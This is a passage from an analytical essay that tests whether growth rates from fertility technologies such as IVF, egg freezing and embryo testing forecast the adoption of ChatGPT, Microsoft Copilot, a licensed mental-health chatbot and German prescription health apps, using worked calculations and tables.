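2. Include every technology that qualifies, even if it failed. A class of embryo tests, for example, should include the early chromosome screening that lowered birth rates. Lilien and colleagues warn that little is known about the sales of failed innovations, so this may take some digging.
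3. Have one person choose the cases and another calculate the forecast.
4. Average at least five or six cases if that many qualify, and publish the result for each one as well.
5. Publish the forecasts from other reasonable classes, so that readers can see how much depends on the choice.
6. Test the class on its own members by leaving one out and forecasting it from the rest.

Forecasts based on the fertility technologies do poorly on the last test. Britain had about 700 egg-freezing patients in 2014 and 5,580 in 2024. Growth at the rate of British IVF births, 0.04 a year, would have produced about 1,040 patients in 2024, which is 81% too low. Growth at the rate of Latin American embryo testing, 0.25 a year, would have produced about 8,500, which is 53% too high. Averaging the two rates gives about 3,000, which is 46% too low. The test also gives these forecasts an advantage, because the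 embryo-testing rate comes from 2017 to 2022 and nobody could have known it in 2014.

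## Testing the fertility curves as a forecast of AI

The uptake of one fertility technology is a poor guide to the uptake of another, but fertility curves might still predict consumer AI well enough to be useful. ChatGPT's growth since 2023 is known, so it can be used to test this. OpenAI counted 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 1.2 billion on 29 September 2026, about 2.9 years later. Suppose a forecaster in 2023 had known only the first number and had applied a growth rate from fertility medicine.

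### ChatGPT at fertility rates

Egg freezing has grown by about 22% a year in both Britain and the United States. At that rate, ChatGPT would have reached:

100 million × 1.22^2.9 ≈ 178 million

The actual number was 6.7 times as high. The units differ, because the egg-freezing series counts people who buy the procedure in a given year, and most of them never need to buy it again, whereas the same person can be a weekly ChatGPT user for years. Counting everyone who has ever frozen eggs would be closer to a count of users, but it wouldn't correct the forecast, because when yearly purchases grow at a steady rate for long enough, the running total grows at the same rate.

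For IVF, the borrowed number is the logit growth rate of its share of British births, 0.042 a year. ChatGPT's 100 million users were 1.7% of the 6 billion people online, a logit of −4.08. After 2.9 years the forecast is:

−4.08 + 2.9 × 0.042 ≈ −3.96, or 1.9% of people online

That is about 113 million users, nearly 11 times the forecast. The comparison mismatches births and people, because a share of births describes a new group of babies each year.

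PGT spread among people who were already having IVF, so the comparison needs a different denominator. The nearest equivalent for ChatGPT is people who were already online. The logit of the share of American IVF cycles with PGT grew by 0.31 a year from 2014 to 2019. At that rate, ChatGPT would have reached 4% of people online, or 240 million. However, the PGT series counts cycles, not people, and doctors often recommend the test, whereas people can start using ChatGPT without a professional's recommendation.

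These are averages over five to twenty years, while ChatGPT was barely a year old in November 2023. Because new products often grow fastest at the start, the last two rows of the table use the periods of fastest growth in the fertility data.

| Growth rate borrowed from | Forecast for September 2026 | Actual number divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|
| IVF, share of British births, 2004–24 | 113 million | 10.6 |
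| Egg-freezing patients, 2014 to the 2020s | 178 million | 6.7 |
| PGT, share of US cycles, 2014–19 | 240 million | 5.0 |
| PGT, share of US cycles, 2014–16 | 360 million | 3.3 |
| US egg-freezing cycles, 2009–13 | 530 million | 2.3 |

Even the best of these forecasts is less than half the true figure, and a forecaster in 2023 would have had no good reason to choose it. The same 2009–13 growth rate produced the forecast that 76,000 American women would freeze their eggs in 2018, nearly six times the actual number.

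Double counting by OpenAI can't explain the misses either. Its user count implied 1.7 times as many American users as a survey found in March 2026. If OpenAI overcounted by the same factor worldwide, and only in the later count, ChatGPT would have had about 700 million real users. The egg-freezing forecast would still be too low by a factor of four.

The growth rates from fertility treatment are much more accurate over a later period. Starting from 800 million weekly users in October 2025, the egg-freezing rate gives 970 million for September 2026, which is 19% too low, and the PGT rate gives 1.04 billion, which is 14% too low. A shorter forecast should have a smaller error, but that doesn't fully explain the improvement. If the egg-freezing error had grown as fast as it did in the original forecast, the new forecast would have been 48% too low after a year.

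The fertility curves were far off for ChatGPT's launch but would have been tolerable guides to its fourth year. The later match is weak evidence that AI has started to behave like embryo testing, because a product whose growth is slowing from a very high rate will match each slower-growing precedent for a while on the way down.

### Household technologies as a rival class

The fertility curves missed by a factor of five or ten, which matters more because at least one other reference class did better. Epoch AI tried a more conventional class of technologies that spread through American homes in the twentieth century, such as electricity, the telephone and the microwave. For each technology, it worked out how long adoption took to reach 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of households. It then fitted a trend line to the times for each threshold and extended the lines to 2022, the year of ChatGPT's release.

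New technologies spread much faster than they used to. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70% of American households, and the telephone took about six. On the fitted line, the time to reach 70% fell from around 40 years for a technology introduced in 1900 to around 17 years for one introduced in 2000. Extending the lines to a technology introduced in 2022 gives about 8 years to reach 10% and 10.5 years to reach 30%.

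Epoch AI estimates that ChatGPT took just under two years to reach 10% of Americans as weekly users, and about six months more to reach 30%. The forecast from the household class was therefore too slow by a factor of about four at both thresholds, or by six years at 10% and eight years at 30%.

The comparison may slightly exaggerate the household class's error, because estimates based on OpenAI's count may overstate how many Americans use ChatGPT. In the March 2026 survey, 31% of American adults had used ChatGPT in the past week, 3.3 years after its release. By that measure, the forecast of 10.5 years was about three times too long. Counting from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, would add about two years to ChatGPT's times and reduce the errors further, to a factor of two or slightly more.

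The selection of the household class is also a problem, because Epoch AI kept only technologies that eventually reached 70% of households and so left out every product that stalled. It also left out the internet, which had not reached 70% by 2005, when the data ended. It reports that this choice did not substantially change its conclusions. But none of the fertility technologies could have qualified, and a forecaster who uses the household class has already assumed that AI will end up in most homes.

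The household trend can also go through the same test as the fertility rates. Going from 10% to 30% in 2.5 years is a logit growth rate of:

(ln(0.3/0.7) − ln(0.1/0.9)) / 2.5 = (−0.85 + 2.20) / 2.5 ≈ 0.54 a year

Applied to ChatGPT's 100 million users in November 2023, it gives about 450 million for September 2026. The number OpenAI announced was 2.7 times as high, but this forecast is still much closer than those from any of the long-run fertility rates. Applied to the 800 million users of October 2025, it gives 1.24 billion, within 4% of the announced number. The calculation is rough because it joins separate trend lines instead of following any one product.

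Most of the household class's error therefore came from predicting too slow a start. Electricity and telephones needed wires to each house, and a household had to buy a microwave before anyone could use it. When ChatGPT arrived, most of its potential users already owned a phone or computer with an internet connection. Epoch AI suggests that better infrastructure explains at least part of the long-term fall in adoption times, and ChatGPT may be an extreme case of this.

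### Why the fertility curves were too slow

ChatGPT differs from fertility treatment in almost every way that could affect its spread. The table lists eight differences and how well the fertility record supports each as an explanation.

| Feature | Fertility treatment | General chatbot | Support from the fertility record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible population | About one couple in ten for IVF | About 6 billion people online | Strong for the ceiling, weak for speed |
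| Cost of a first try | $12,400 or more for a US IVF cycle | Nothing | Strong, but the effect is modest |
| Physical burden | Injections, scans and sedation | None | Indirect |
| Need for scarce specialists | Doctors, embryologists and laboratories | None for the user | Moderate |
| Licensing | Strict in Britain, looser in the US | Little for general use | Mixed |
| Frequency of use | A few times in a lifetime | Often daily | None; conjecture |
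| Speed of feedback | Weeks to years | Seconds | Mostly against |
| Ease of stopping | Between cycles, with money already spent | At any moment | None; conjecture |

The evidence is best for price, because of insurance mandates and changes in public funding, but price can explain only a small part of the difference in growth between ChatGPT and IVF. Making IVF nearly free might add about 0.07 a year to its logit growth rate for a decade. That is less than a tenth of the gap between ChatGPT's rate over the whole test (0.93) and that of British IVF births (0.04).

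The size of the eligible population mainly affects how far uptake can grow, since most people never need IVF. Uptake can still grow quickly in a small market. Egg freezing appeals to a narrow group, but it grew five times as fast as British IVF.

No study has measured how uptake of IVF changes when the injections are removed. The closest available evidence is a comparison of IVF with PGT in the same American clinics. A patient already having IVF can add PGT without extra injections, and PGT's logit growth rate was about six times that of IVF births. This suggests that the physical burden of IVF slows its uptake, but PGT also costs less than a full cycle and doctors often recommend it, so the burden may explain only part of the difference.

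The evidence that uptake depends on the supply of specialists is that use of fertility treatment rose gradually after insurance mandates, which may have been because clinics needed time to expand. OpenAI needs data centres to serve more people, but a new user doesn't have to wait for one to open nearby.

Licensing can stop adoption altogether, as French law did for most elective egg freezing before 2021, but egg freezing grew quickly in Britain under strict rules.

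PGT-A spread fastest of the fertility technologies, even though it gave its users no clear sign that it had helped. Quick feedback may matter more for keeping users than for attracting them.

The effects of frequent use and easy stopping on adoption are guesswork. Someone who uses a chatbot every day has many chances to show it to a friend, and someone who can quit at any time risks little by trying it. Both ideas are plausible, but we can't test them with the fertility technologies, because people use all three rarely and can't easily abandon any of them without losing money. Three technologies are also too few to separate eight explanations.

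### Embryo testing and AI in office software

Of the three fertility technologies, PGT is the closest match for AI features that companies sell as extras to existing customers. One example is Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that works inside Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs. Businesses pay for it on top of their ordinary subscriptions, much as an IVF patient pays for PGT on top of her treatment. In both cases, the buyer may find it hard to tell whether the extra is worth the money.

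Copilot is not quite consumer AI, because employers choose it for their staff. But Microsoft publishes the number of paid seats (one seat is a subscription for one worker) for both Copilot and the underlying software, so adoption has a clear denominator:

- In January 2026, Copilot had 15 million seats out of 450 million, or 3.3%, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft 365 Exceeds 450 Million Commercial Paid Seats* (2026).
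- In July, it had more than 30 million, according to Microsoft's *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* (2026).
- In October, the underlying software had 470 million seats, as reported by Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results*.

If the underlying total was about 463 million in July, Copilot's share was then 6.5%. The logit growth rate over the half-year was:

(ln(0.065/0.935) − ln(0.033/0.967)) / 0.5 ≈ 1.4 a year

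That is more than four times PGT's rate. Applying PGT's rate of 0.31 a year to the 15 million seats in January would have predicted about 18 million in July. That forecast would have been too low by a factor of 1.7 after only six months, in what should have been the most favourable comparison.

PGT took 17 years from its first clinical use to reach about 4% of American IVF cycles. Copilot, which did not exist before 2023, took less than four years to pass the same share of Microsoft's business seats. It would reach half of those seats in mid-2028 if it kept growing at its recent rate, but not until early 2035 at PGT's rate.

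The units of measurement again make AI adoption look faster. A clinic reports PGT only when it has tested an embryo, while Microsoft counts a Copilot seat when someone pays for it, even if the worker never uses it. One purchase can also cover a whole workforce, whereas each patient decides separately whether to have PGT. Microsoft reports that the number of customers with more than 50,000 Copilot seats rose more than sevenfold in a year.

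Some customers may be getting Copilot because it comes in a licence they bought for other software. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) describes a new licence, already with millions of paid seats, that combines Copilot with security software and tools for managing AI agents.

The number of people using Copilot would be a better guide, but Microsoft gave no new total in October. It said only that daily users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year. Four quarters of 50% growth would multiply users by about 5.1 (1.5^4), so growth in daily use shows no sign of slowing yet.

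PGT may still be a useful guide to how far such a product can spread, because it is common within American IVF but rare among all births. Copilot's 30 million seats are 6.5% of Microsoft's business seats and equivalent to less than 0.4% of the world's population.

### A forecast for a licensed mental-health chatbot

The fertility curves should work better for an AI product that shares the features that slowed the uptake of fertility treatments. One candidate is a chatbot that a regulator has approved to treat depression or anxiety and that patients can get only through a clinician. It would need a licence and a specialist's time, only a minority of people would have a use for it, and they might wait weeks to find out whether it had helped.

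No such product is on sale in the United States. As of November 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care, according to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a briefing from Congress's audit office. Two companies have advertised that their chatbots have an FDA designation allowing faster review, but the designation does not guarantee approval. In August, the FDA was still asking the public how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026).

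*Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracking page on an app maker's website, gives some signs of where the rules may be heading. It lists four prescription apps for psychiatric conditions that the FDA has cleared since 2024, none of which uses generative AI. It also describes an FDA pilot that covers devices for depression or anxiety, provided patients use them alongside outpatient treatment supervised by a clinician. A chatbot approved on those terms would be an extra for people already in care, as PGT is.

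The table shows the forecast share of American adults using a licensed mental-health chatbot in 2032. A growth rate can't be applied to zero users, so the forecast assumes that the FDA authorises the first such chatbot in 2027 and that 2028 is its first full year on sale. The growth rates come from the fertility record, and the assumption that they apply to chatbots is part of the test.

| | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
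|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of adults using it in 2028 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.1% | Assumption |
| Logit growth rate per year | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.31 | British IVF births, US egg freezing, US PGT |
| Ceiling | 0.5% | 2% | 10% | Assumption |
| **Share of adults using it in 2032** | **0.012%** | **0.11%** | **0.34%** | Calculated |
| Number of adults | 31,000 | 290,000 | 890,000 | Calculated for 265 million adults |

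The high ceiling is the share of American adults who already use chatbots for emotional support or advice. Because the ceilings are below 100%, the calculation replaces the share of non-users with the share still to be won. For the middle case:

0.05 / (2 − 0.05) × e^(4 × 0.20) ≈ 0.057

2% × 0.057 / 1.057 ≈ 0.11%

Changing one input at a time, with the others at their middle values, reveals how little of the forecast comes from the fertility record:

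| Input changed | Result with low value | Result with high value |
|---|---|---|
| Starting share | 0.02% | 0.21% |
| Growth rate | 0.06% | 0.16% |
| Ceiling | 0.10% | 0.11% |

The assumed starting share can change the forecast almost tenfold, while the growth rate changes it less than threefold. The ceiling hardly matters over four years, even though its high value is 20 times its low one. A good estimate of first-year users would therefore help a forecaster more than any choice among the fertility technologies.

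The true figure could also be lower than the low case, since the FDA might not approve anything. An approved chatbot would also have to compete with free ones. GAO reports that nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, though experts warn that general-purpose chatbots are not designed for this and can be dangerous. Someone who can already talk to ChatGPT may see little reason to make an appointment for an approved chatbot, just as most fertile couples see little reason to have IVF.

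### Germany's prescription health apps

Germany's prescription health apps provide a partial check. Since 2020, doctors there have been able to prescribe approved apps, and statutory health insurance, which covers about 74 million people, pays for them. Patients can also apply directly to their insurer. Each patient receives a code that unlocks an app, usually for 90 days. Most of the apps are structured programmes for particular conditions, so they resemble a licensed chatbot more in how they reach patients than in their technology.

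GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the insurers' national association, counted the codes that patients redeemed:

| Period | Codes redeemed | Growth on the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 to December 2021 | 65,000 | – |
| 2022 | 145,000 | – |
| 2023 | 229,000 | 58% |
| 2024 | 427,000 | 87% |
| 2025 | 695,000 | 63% |

Mental-health apps accounted for 165,400 of the codes in 2025. If each code went to a different person, that would be about 0.22% of insured people, but 17% of patients get a repeat prescription, so the share is probably nearer 0.2%. This share is above the middle American forecast of 0.11% for a similar stage and below the high forecast of 0.34%.

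The level does not test the forecast independently, because the middle starting share of 0.05% is close to the share at which the German mental-health apps seem to have started. Patients redeemed 426,000 codes for these apps over the whole period. If growth was steady, that total and the 2025 figure imply about 32,000 codes in the first period, or 0.04% of insured people, and growth of about 50% a year since. PGT's rate amounts to about 36% a year for a product this rare, so even the fastest long-run fertility rate was too slow to match the apps.

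The fertility rates were still much less wrong for the German apps than for ChatGPT. Applying PGT's growth rate to the 145,000 codes for all apps in 2022 gives 367,000 for 2025, and the actual number was 1.9 times as high. The same rate missed ChatGPT by a factor of five over almost the same length of time. The egg-freezing rate missed the apps by a factor of 2.6 and ChatGPT by 6.7. This is the best evidence that the fertility class suits AI products with slow features better than it suits general chatbots, though it comes from only one country's programme.

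One product caused most of the remaining error. Oviva Direkt, an app for obesity, grew from 126,000 codes in 2024 to 307,000 in 2025, when it made up 44% of the total. Without it, the total grew 29% that year, between the rates for egg freezing and PGT. But a forecaster in 2022 couldn't have known which app to leave out, and removing the biggest success afterwards would make almost any forecast of slow growth look good.

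GKV-Spitzenverband attributes much of the rise to heavy marketing and to services that help customers get a prescription or medical certificate quickly. It represents the insurers who pay for the apps, so it has a reason to complain. If it is right, though, growth was fastest where a company had made the specialist less of an obstacle.

For other apps, the obstacle seems real. Some patients interviewed for *Problems and Barriers Regarding the Admission, Financing, and Service Provision* said they did not want to use the apps because getting a prescription was so complicated. The study also found that doctors and patients knew too little about the apps. Patients did not use 18% of the codes that insurers issued. A low price alone evidently does not produce growth like ChatGPT's. Prescription apps cost German patients little or nothing, yet in 2025 even the region with the highest use had only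 1,142 redeemed codes per 100,000 insured people.

### When to abandon the comparison

The forecast for 2032 needs a rule for rejecting the fertility class before then. The rule should depend on growth, because the forecast takes only growth from the class. The starting share is a separate assumption, so an error in it would not be evidence against the class.

The fastest growth in the fertility record was in American egg freezing, which grew by about 80% a year around 2010. A reasonable rule is to discard the reference class if the number of people using licensed mental-health chatbots grows by more than 80% a year for two years running. The rule should ignore growth from the first year to the second, because almost any successful product grows quickly from a tiny base. *Digital Health Applications (DiGAs) on a Fast Track* reports that German app prescriptions tripled from 41,000 in the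 first reporting year to 124,000 in the second, then rose by 69% to 209,000 in the third.

Under this rule, the German apps would have narrowly failed to rule out the class. Redeemed codes grew by 87% in 2024 and 63% in 2025.

A change in how people get the chatbot would be a reason to drop the comparison without waiting for two years of data. If the FDA let companies sell a licensed chatbot without a clinician's involvement, or OpenAI added one to ChatGPT for everybody, the chatbot would lose most of the features that made fertility treatment a sensible precedent. The number of people already using the app that offers it would then be a better starting point for a forecast than any fertility curve.
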